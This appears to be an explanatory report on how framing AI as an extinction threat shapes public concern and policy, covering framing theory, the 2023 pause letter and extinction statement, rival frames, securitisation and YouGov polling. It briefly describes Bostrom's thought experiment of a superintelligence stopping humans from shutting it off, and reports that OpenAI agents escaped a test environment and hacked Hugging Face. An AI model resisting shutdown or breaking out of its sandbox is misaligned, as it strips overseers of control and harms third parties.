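# AI as an existential threat: how the framing affects public concern and policy, and how tests of AI risk are used

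## What it means to frame AI as an existential threat

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill everyone, or permanently take control from humans, predates any machine that might do so. Mathematicians, philosophers and novelists discussed it for decades before the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed it in a signed statement in 2023. It has since become an ordinary political topic, which senators hold panels on and columnists argue about. A public statement of this claim is called an extinction warning. Critics say such warnings are speculation or advertising, or that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing (the distraction hypothesis).

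Researchers can study how warnings about AI affect the public and governments without first settling whether the warnings are true, since a false warning can change a law and people can ignore a true one.

### Frames and framing effects

A frame, as Entman (1993) defines it in *Framing*, presents an issue by selecting aspects of it that define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement or suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, the Cold War frame in American news, civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the judgement, and American support for the other side the remedy. A frame need not do all four, and what it omits can matter as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War, Entman noted, American coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. The frame omitted negotiation,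 so negotiation won few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

A framing effect is a change in people's opinions caused by how an issue is presented. The two kinds of framing effect support quite different conclusions.

In an equivalence effect, people respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes. The classic example, which Entman retells, is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody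 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Emphasis effects are a looser category than equivalence effects. The overview *Equivalence and emphasis frames* distinguishes the two by whether the frames are logically equivalent. Emphasis frames are not, because they highlight different aspects of an issue and carry different information. Entman cites survey work in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

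Nearly all framing of AI is emphasis framing, which draws attention to some aspects of a subject over others. For example, a test might compare a text about extinction with one about biased hiring software. These texts describe different dangers, so a reader who changes their mind may have learned something new. An equivalence test would instead describe the same risk in two ways, such as "a 5% chance of extinction" and "a 95% chance that humanity survives".

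Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. People constantly meet competing frames about AI, so this last result is probably the better guide to the effects of framing AI.

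### What counts as existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Definitions by two philosophers differ in scope. Nick Bostrom's, from 2013, covers all Earth-originating intelligent life, while Atoosa Kasirzadeh's, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), covers only humanity.

Extinction is only one of the outcomes that would count as existential. People might survive in a world where AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can take that power back. If this loss of control were permanent and drastic enough, it would be existential even if nobody died. Someone can find permanent loss of control plausible and extinction far-fetched, so a poll question about one cannot replace a question about the other.

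Kasirzadeh distinguishes existential risks from AI by how fast they unfold. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. The argument for it relies mostly on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that such a system would protect itself and remove obstacles whatever its goal, because doing so helps achieve nearly any goal. Bostrom combines the two in a thought experiment in which a superintelligence whose goal is to make paper clips has reason to stop humans from switching it off, and could also use the atoms in their bodies as material.

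Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence. Smaller harms such as misinformation, lost privacy, biased decisions, malicious use and economic disruption interact over years and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a serious problem. The comparison makes the path conceivable, but whether AI's harms compound in this way is an empirical question. The hypothesis also challenges the common separation of existential risk from AI's other harms. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI risk, said in an interview that year that his concerns differed from those of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the AI industry, because hers were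 not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, the harms that concern Gebru are part of how an existential catastrophe would happen.

### The warnings up to March 2023

Kasirzadeh traces the worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 alluded to machines dominating humanity, and through the mathematicians Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which could design even better ones, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea informally online after 2000, and Bostrom developed it in academic work, especially his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

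The warning also reached a mass audience that year. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote of systems "out-manipulating human leaders" and building weapons that humans could not understand, a passage quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). In October, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

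The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, went further than these warnings by making demands of AI companies. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months earlier and its successor model, GPT-4, that same month. The institute is a non-profit whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, and the total later passed 31,000.

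The letter does not use the word "extinction". It poses four questions, about propaganda, automating jobs away, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and "loss of control of our civilization". It also calls for watermarking, audits, a dedicated regulator and liability for harm. The letter framed the risks broadly, but much of the criticism was of its specific remedy, a pause in training more powerful systems. Margaret Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google and whose work the letter cited, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

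### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." More than 350 people had signed it by its release, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). No leader of Meta signed. Kasirzadeh also signed, so at least one signatory was open to the possibility of a slow catastrophe as well as a sudden one.

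Analysed using Entman's four functions of framing, the sentence commits nobody to much. It defines the problem as extinction, without mentioning loss of control. It gives the cause as "AI" and doesn't mention the makers, although they were among the signatories. Its only judgement is that the matter deserves priority, and it assigns no blame. The remedy, "mitigating", could mean a treaty, a research grant or a ban.

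That lack of content probably made the coalition possible. *Fortune* (2023) noted that many who signed the new sentence had not signed the pause letter. Altman had criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new sentence was no more nuanced, as *Fortune* remarked, but it did not call for a pause.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war shapes the statement's framing more than its verb does. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that the public paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries have cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so they should make the same effort on AI. Both comparisons point towards governments and international agreements, and neither involves a product that companies sell to the public. If the drafters had chosen aircraft,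 medicines or tobacco, a reader might have thought first of licensing, recalls and lawsuits. This is an interpretation of the text, and only an experiment could show whether audiences respond that way. The signatories also said that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority alongside these other risks, without claiming that the risks were equally probable. The center's own headline blurred this distinction by putting the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War".

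The sentence gives no likelihood, date or mechanism, and mentions no harm that AI is already causing. The center did address present harms elsewhere. Hendrycks listed misinformation and malicious use among the "immediate" risks in the press release, and the web page for the *Statement on AI Risk* has a preamble that mentions a "broad spectrum" of urgent dangers. The preamble also explains that the statement is brief because people found the most severe risks hard to raise, and the center wanted to make it widely known how many experts took them seriously. But the sentence can be quoted without its preamble, as it was when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September.

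The view that AI could cause human extinction has kept the support of its signatories and gained that of some politicians. A 2025 Future of Life Institute statement, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime.

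### The rival frames

The oldest organised reply puts present harms first. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) appeared nine days after the date on the pause letter, which had cited their paper. It identified the problem as exploited workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It blamed companies acting for profit and insisted that builders, not "artifacts", be held accountable. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their systems produce, and they wanted the gig workers, artists and migrants whom AI affects to have a say. Much as Entman had with Iraq, they also objected to the choice of remedies on offer, arguing that debating a pause means accepting a path on which "our only choice is how fast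 to run".

Their charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is overstated, because the letter mentions propaganda and calls for liability. The charge is fair about labour and data, which the letter leaves out.

The same people still hold this frame, and others have joined them. In an October 2026 interview, Gebru said that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulators (Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026)). Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call the evidence for doom scenarios thin or "even nonexistent". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, puts data centres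 and AI weapons first. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), treats the warnings as a pitch for investment. The left is divided, however. Phillips, writing in the same magazine in the same month, accepts that there is hype but argues that the danger is real.

A milder version gives present harms priority but still treats existential risk as a concern. Brookings argued for this in July 2025, partly on the ground that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, a premise that no longer holds.

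Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the idea of AI as a normal technology in a 2025 essay of that name. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term is not dismissive. They argue that a technology's effects arrive only as fast as firms and institutions adopt it, which takes decades, and that people can keep control by familiar means. They recommend resilience and see no need for drastic limits on who may build what. Their view is mainly a forecast about pace, so it could turn out wrong in a way that a complaint about stolen data, which is not a forecast, could not.

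People who frame AI as a national race see the danger as coming second, usually to China. The Trump administration has been the main proponent of this frame since 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. In this frame, foreign rivals and domestic rules could cause the country to lose, and the remedies are data centres, energy and lighter regulation.

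In the abundance frame, the problem is disease, poverty and slow growth, and AI is the remedy. The investor Marc Andreessen holds this view without reservations. Altman and Amodei have also written long essays on the good that AI could do, yet both signed the extinction statement. Even the pause letter promised a "long AI summer". Bender and colleagues explain the overlap by calling "doomers" and "boosters" two sides of one coin, since both believe that very powerful AI is inevitable. Their account of the shared premise is accurate enough, but it doesn't show that the fear is insincere, because anyone who expects a technology to cure most diseases has grounds to expect that it could also do enormous damage.

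### What a test for AI risk can judge

People on all sides appeal to tests, and the phrase "a test for AI risk" covers four different things.

Readers can use some tests of AI risk to evaluate claims. One such test for an extinction warning is a checklist covering who is speaking, what they stand to gain, what mechanism they propose, and what would prove them wrong. The answers help readers judge how much to trust the warning, though a speaker who owns shares in an AI company may still be right.

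Other tests judge a trend. Someone names in advance an event, called a warning sign or canary, that should make people take the risk more seriously if it happens. Naming it in advance is essential because people who interpret an event only afterwards tend to fit it to the frame they already had. For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Phillips counts this as evidence of danger, while Bender and colleagues recommend an article that rejects the idea of models "escaping".

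A third kind of judgement is a probability, such as p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparable. Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past extinctions, so evaluating them mostly means examining the assumptions behind them.

Finally, a model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A threshold is a result or quantity, fixed in advance, that triggers a duty, a safeguard or a halt. The pause letter included a threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", but gave no measure of power. It also called for future systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials, and left laboratories and outside experts to work out during the pause what evidence would meet that standard.

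## Theories of how extinction warnings act on people and governments

A warning can change opinions or laws whether or not it would pass any such test. Psychologists, political scientists and critics of the AI industry explain this effect differently. Much of the psychology is based on research into familiar dangers such as cancer and AIDS, so it may not apply to a danger that nobody has experienced.

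### Fear and remedies

Many extinction warnings resemble fear appeals, messages that describe a severe and likely danger to persuade people to act. One of the main theories of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which Witte applied to public risk warnings in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

In Witte's account, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there. Witte uses this to explain why Americans mostly ignored radon, a gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer, although home tests were cheap and simple. If the threat seems serious, the person then judges whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who believes both tries to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen.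 Someone who doesn't tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulation. People switch from controlling the danger to controlling the fear at what Witte calls the critical point, where the perceived threat begins to outweigh the perceived efficacy. Past that point, a more frightening message should make them less likely to act.

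If this is right, extinction warnings are unusually likely to fail. Witte expected people to feel both frightened and powerless about dangers that are dreaded and unfamiliar, such as nuclear reactor accidents. In a poll Witte cites, taken after the Chernobyl disaster, 11% of people near two French nuclear sites wanted information about accident risks, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public in an accident. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement describes the worst possible harm and gives readers nothing to do about it. The pause letter offered a remedy, but only laboratories and governments could carry it out.

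The model also implies that a person can see AI as a serious threat without being afraid of it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) makes this distinction, treating fear as the result of perceiving both a high threat and a low ability to cope with it. Polls therefore don't measure fear if they ask only how dangerous AI is.

Research on fear appeals supports part of Witte's model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. Messages that offered no reassurance about a remedy were weaker, as the model implies, but they didn't backfire, and neither did fear appeals under any other condition the paper examined. This is evidence against the critical point, or at least against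 the idea that ordinary messages often reach it. However, participants in an experiment have to look at the message, so such studies could easily miss people who would have turned away outside the experiment.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tested the two beliefs about remedies separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had more influence when they included information that the remedy works, but telling people that they were able to carry it out made no difference. This result helps campaigners on AI, since few readers can do anything about a company's training run, but campaigners could still argue that a particular law would work. However, the remedies in this research, such as tetanus vaccination and safer passwords, typically protect the person who adopts them, while the benefit to any one supporter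 of a treaty is much harder to see.

*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on an online forum, extends the model to policymakers. It predicts that policymakers who think the risk is severe but doubt that their regulatory tools work will put off decisions or make speeches instead of acting. The essay offers historical examples but does not test this prediction. Officials also have incentives, such as re-election, that a frightened reader of a health leaflet does not.

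The model's most useful prediction for AI is that an extinction warning will raise support for action more if it comes with a credible remedy. If experiments repeatedly found no difference, the model would be a poor guide to how people respond to AI warnings. The stronger claim, that a warning without a remedy reduces support compared with no warning, already looks doubtful.

### Barriers to extinction messages

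Some people who believe that AI could cause extinction still advise against leading with that warning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want a public movement for stricter AI policy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that three features of human psychology prevent extinction warnings from creating one.

People tend to avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make them anxious, and they defend themselves by holding more tightly to their existing view of the world. A message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore catch people's attention and then provoke them to dismiss it.

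Another barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate the growth of anything that keeps doubling. The traditional example is a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second and four on the third, which soon requires more rice than exists. Many extinction scenarios depend on AI systems improving their successors at an accelerating rate. A reader who imagines steady growth will find these scenarios unrealistic.

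Finally, people engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture one, but Trippenbach and colleagues think they also make the danger seem fictional. They contrast this with the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in an AI chatbot. They report that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in August 2025 when such deaths were in the news.

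The argument about death has the weakest support. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 studies, 89 of which used messages that mentioned death, and the results supported none of the three predictions they took from terror management theory. Those predictions concerned self-esteem and delayed effects, so the results don't rule out avoidance, but they give campaigners little reason to think that mentioning death makes a warning fail. Exponential growth bias is better established, though a reader can accept Hinton's word that there is a danger without working through the growth rates.

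The lack of a personal connection is the most plausible barrier, but nuclear war does not fit this explanation easily. The 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion about a kind of war that nobody had experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions remembered bombed cities. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can link almost any successful warning to personal experience.

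Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the gap between concern and salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranked AI below problems such as war and unemployment. Psychological barriers could explain this gap, but so could the simpler possibility that people think the catastrophe is unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that both experts and the public hold that view, and someone who holds it can reasonably worry about the catastrophe while caring more about everyday problems.

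If the barriers are real, repeated extinction warnings should barely change salience. Messages about jobs or children should do more to make people act, which is what Trippenbach and colleagues found in their own message test. A lasting rise in salience caused by extinction warnings alone would contradict the claim that these barriers exist.

### Whether one worry displaces another

Critics who put present harms first complain instead that extinction warnings work too well. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

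Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated this distraction hypothesis as a formal argument. Its first premise is that extinction warnings have four effects: they increase hype and investment, help executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, let companies steer the public conversation towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that these effects would distract from present harms. For each effect, they considered whether it exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would draw anything away from present harms. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. How plausible it is depends a good deal on whether people think the warnings displace individual concern, public attention or money.

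The version about individual concern relies on the idea of a finite pool of worry, in which becoming more anxious about one threat leaves less anxiety for others. The sudden arrival of COVID-19 let researchers test this. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also used the pandemic as a natural experiment in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* and found limited evidence for the hypothesis. The rival view is that worry spreads, so that someone who becomes alarmed about one danger from AI grows more suspicious of the rest. This seems especially likely when both dangers come from the same companies. Political scientists at the University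 of Zurich tested the question directly for AI in three online experiments and also found no loss of concern about present harms.

Attention is more plausibly limited than worry, since a newspaper has only one front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Sisco and colleagues doubted that there was a finite pool of worry but thought there might be one of attention. Swoboda and colleagues argue against such a trade-off between extinction warnings and present harms, noting that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. But ChatGPT drew attention to all aspects of AI, so attention to present harms could have risen and still be lower than it would have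 been without the extinction warnings. The warnings could also affect whose views are heard, even if the topics discussed stay the same. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Nature that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

The version about money covers two separate claims. One is that extinction warnings attract investors to AI companies. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings were responsible. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The other claim is that research and charitable grants go to existential risk at the expense of present harms. This trade-off is easy to imagine, because a foundation with a fixed annual budget has less for one cause if it gives more to the other. Swoboda and colleagues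 reply that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding, but this doesn't show how much they would have received otherwise.

Some arguments about priorities don't depend on displacement. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on present harms could also help prevent extinction threats. Swoboda and colleagues largely agree but acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data may help with present harms and do nothing about extinction. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that Nature's editorial had ignored the consequences of being wrong. Their objection is a reason to discuss extinction even if other topics get less attention.

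Each version of the hypothesis could be false even if the others are true. If individual concern is finite, people who read an extinction warning should worry less about bias or fraud than people who do not. If attention is finite, coverage of present harms and hearings on them should fall below their expected level when extinction warnings increase. If money is finite, funders should move grants from present harms to extinction risk. On the rival view, concern, attention and funding should rise together for both causes.

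### Securitisation

In a 1998 book on security, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde addressed how a government comes to treat something as an emergency, which individual worry doesn't explain. In their theory, securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps of securitisation. A speaker with authority, such as a minister or an expert, declares that something with a claim to survival, such as a state, a national identity or a species, is in mortal danger. The speaker says that ordinary politics can't deal with the danger and calls for emergency measures. This is a securitising move, and it succeeds only if the relevant audience, which may be the public or other officials, accepts both the threat and the measures. Success doesn't depend on how many people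 the danger kills. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, but governments treat them as an ordinary policy problem, while they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The theory's founders were wary of securitisation for this reason. Some critics answer that a few dangers, such as climate change, are serious enough to warrant it.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the media. They class the Center for AI Safety's sentence as a securitising move that presents humanity as a whole as under threat. The sentence describes a threat to survival but calls for no exceptional measure, and governments can make something "a global priority" through ordinary politics. The pause letter is a better example because it called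 on governments to impose a moratorium.

The government texts in the study rarely present humanity as the thing to protect. About 20% of the coded passages in Biden's executive order concerned regulation and under 2% concerned militarisation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, the figures were about 3% and 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Officials wrote about AI either as a risk to manage or as a contest between states. Word counts can't show what an audience accepted, but the policy measures support the same conclusion. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare with ordinary rules for medicines and aircraft. They think compulsory government control of all systems above a certain capability would probably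 require securitisation first.

Up to mid-2025, the American government had not accepted the move on behalf of humanity. It had gone further in treating AI as a matter of national security. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a case of successful securitisation. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. That would be an exceptional measure, but it would hasten the development that extinction warnings are about. The permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026 would also be exceptional, but it would restrict AI development. Congress is the audience that has to accept the case for the ban, and announcing a bill doesn't show that it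 has.

The theory conflicts with the argument about psychological barriers over the effect of abstractness. Trippenbach and colleagues think people are hard to mobilise because extinction is abstract. *High vs. Low AGI* treats abstractness as an advantage for the speaker, because people have no direct experience with which to contradict the threat. Each could be true of a different audience. A few officials may adopt emergency measures without a mass movement behind them, and a public with no strong views may let them. Stritzel (2007) complained that the theory is often too vague, and this is an example, because "the audience has accepted it" means little until someone specifies which audience.

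Securitisation theory still predicts that when an audience accepts an extinction warning as a matter of survival, its support should rise for bans, secrecy or emergency powers, and not only for ordinary regulation. If people who believe the warning still want only licences and safety tests, securitisation is the wrong description of their response.

### Hype and self-interest

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies securitisation theory to AI, notes that the audience must accept the speaker's authority. Critics who call the warnings hype dispute that authority. Some accuse company leaders of advertising, reasoning that a product that could end the world must be powerful and therefore worth investing in. Others accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, through rules that established companies can help write, or can afford to follow when smaller rivals can't.

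These charges seem to conflict over regulation. Nature's editorial argued that doomsday talk weakens the case for it, whereas those who allege capture assume that companies invite it. Both can be true if a company wants light rules for hypothetical future systems and none for the products it sells now. So a chief executive's general support for regulation is poor evidence of either sincerity or capture. The specific rules the company supports, and what they would cost it, are better evidence.

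However, many of the people who warn have nothing to sell, and some lose by speaking. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Academics and members of civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside the chief executives. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening legislators would be a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that wanted the public to be afraid would have had little reason to restrict such reports.

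The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because a cigarette company gains nothing by saying that cigarettes are deadly, while an AI company might gain by saying that its next model will be dangerously capable. The OpenAI complaint does not settle the matter either, because a company could welcome vague talk about future danger and still suppress specific reports about its own conduct. Independence is also a matter of degree. Academics can benefit from grants and publicity, and campaign groups depend on donors who share their concerns. Uuk, one of the people who assessed the distraction hypothesis, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. These interests do not show that a warning is false, but they do mean that agreement among people with different interests is better evidence than a statement by chief executives alone.

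If self-interest drives the warnings, executives should issue more of them when raising money and should favor rules that burden competitors over rules that restrict their own current products. People with no stake should be noticeably less worried than people with one. If a company consistently backed costly, binding limits on itself, that would be strong evidence against the charge. Telling audiences that a speaker stands to profit should also make the warning less persuasive to them.

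The theories differ in what they predict after people meet an extinction warning:

| Theory | Concern | Salience | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear appeals | Rises, unless people see no remedy and deny the danger | Rises if people believe in a remedy | Rises most when the warning includes a credible remedy |
| Psychological barriers | Changes little | Stays low | Rises less than after messages about jobs or children |
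| Distraction | Rises for extinction, falls for present harms | Extinction gains attention, present harms lose it | Moves from rules on present harms to rules on future systems |
| Mutual reinforcement | Rises for both | Rises for both | Rises for both |
| Securitisation, if the audience accepts the move | Rises | Rises sharply | Moves towards bans and emergency powers |
| Hype and capture | Rises less when people know the speaker profits | No clear prediction | Rises for rules that suit established companies |

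## What opinion surveys show, and how question wording changes the answers

Opinion surveys can check some of these predictions. They measure concern, salience and support for regulation, and a few pollsters have repeated the same question for years. But between 2023 and mid-2026, the share of Americans who appeared to take extinction from AI seriously ranged from 4% to more than half, depending on the question.

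### Three years of the same question

Most surveys on AI are snapshots, and comparable figures over several years are rare, as Our World in Data points out. The longest comparable series on extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov. It began on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 US adults. The poll asked how concerned people were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". Respondents could say they were very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. Later polls in the series had much smaller samples.

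| Dates | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 43% |
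| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points between the spring of 2023 and YouGov's low at the end of 2024, and by the spring of 2026 it had almost returned to its earlier level. The smaller polls have margins of error of three to four points, so two of them usually have to differ by five or six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall and the recovery are both larger than that, but the rise from 37% to 43% that YouGov (2025) reported between March and June is only just large enough.

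In the latest poll, YouGov (2026), 18% of people were unsure, up from 13% in April 2023. Among those who gave an opinion, the concerned share fell from about 53% in April 2023 to 43% in March 2025, then rose to 54% in 2026, so the pattern is the same without the undecided.

YouGov's polls give little support to the idea that extinction warnings steadily raise concern. Concern was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in November, although the Center for AI Safety had published its statement in May. Concern might have fallen further without the statement, so the polls don't rule out an effect. The polls are even weaker evidence about the effect of the pause letter, because YouGov first asked the question after the letter appeared.

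Concern about extinction rose again in 2025 and 2026 as Americans became more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in the 2026 poll. Some of the renewed concern may therefore be part of a broader dislike of AI, which people could have acquired from chatbots, layoffs or synthetic videos rather than from warnings about extinction.

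YouGov also recruits from an opt-in panel, which anybody can join, and weights the answers to match the population. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves opt-in polls out of its comparison of American surveys because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. The true level of concern about extinction could therefore be quite different from 45%. The trend is more reliable than the level if the panel's biases have stayed roughly the same.

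### What "concerned" means

The first YouGov poll drew criticism for the questions it asked before the one on extinction. One was about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another mentioned the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". A week later YouGov ran a second poll to test whether these questions had caused the alarm. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about the pause to later in the survey, and asked about eight other threats as well. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so the earlier questions had probably not created the concern.

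The second poll also showed that saying you are concerned about a threat can mean very little. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many were concerned about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. But 25% were concerned about an alien invasion. Presumably few of them worry about it much, and some of the concern about every threat on the list, including AI, must come from people who will say they are somewhat concerned about almost anything a pollster mentions.

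Before naming any threat, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. Far more people worried about nuclear extinction, even though it is one form of human extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Whatever the reason, naming a cause seems to raise concern, though for AI the difference was only three points, which could be chance.

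In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% said they were. About a month later, 45% said they were concerned that AI would. Since AI is a technology, the first figure would have been at least as large as the second if people had answered consistently. The gap is again small enough to be due to chance.

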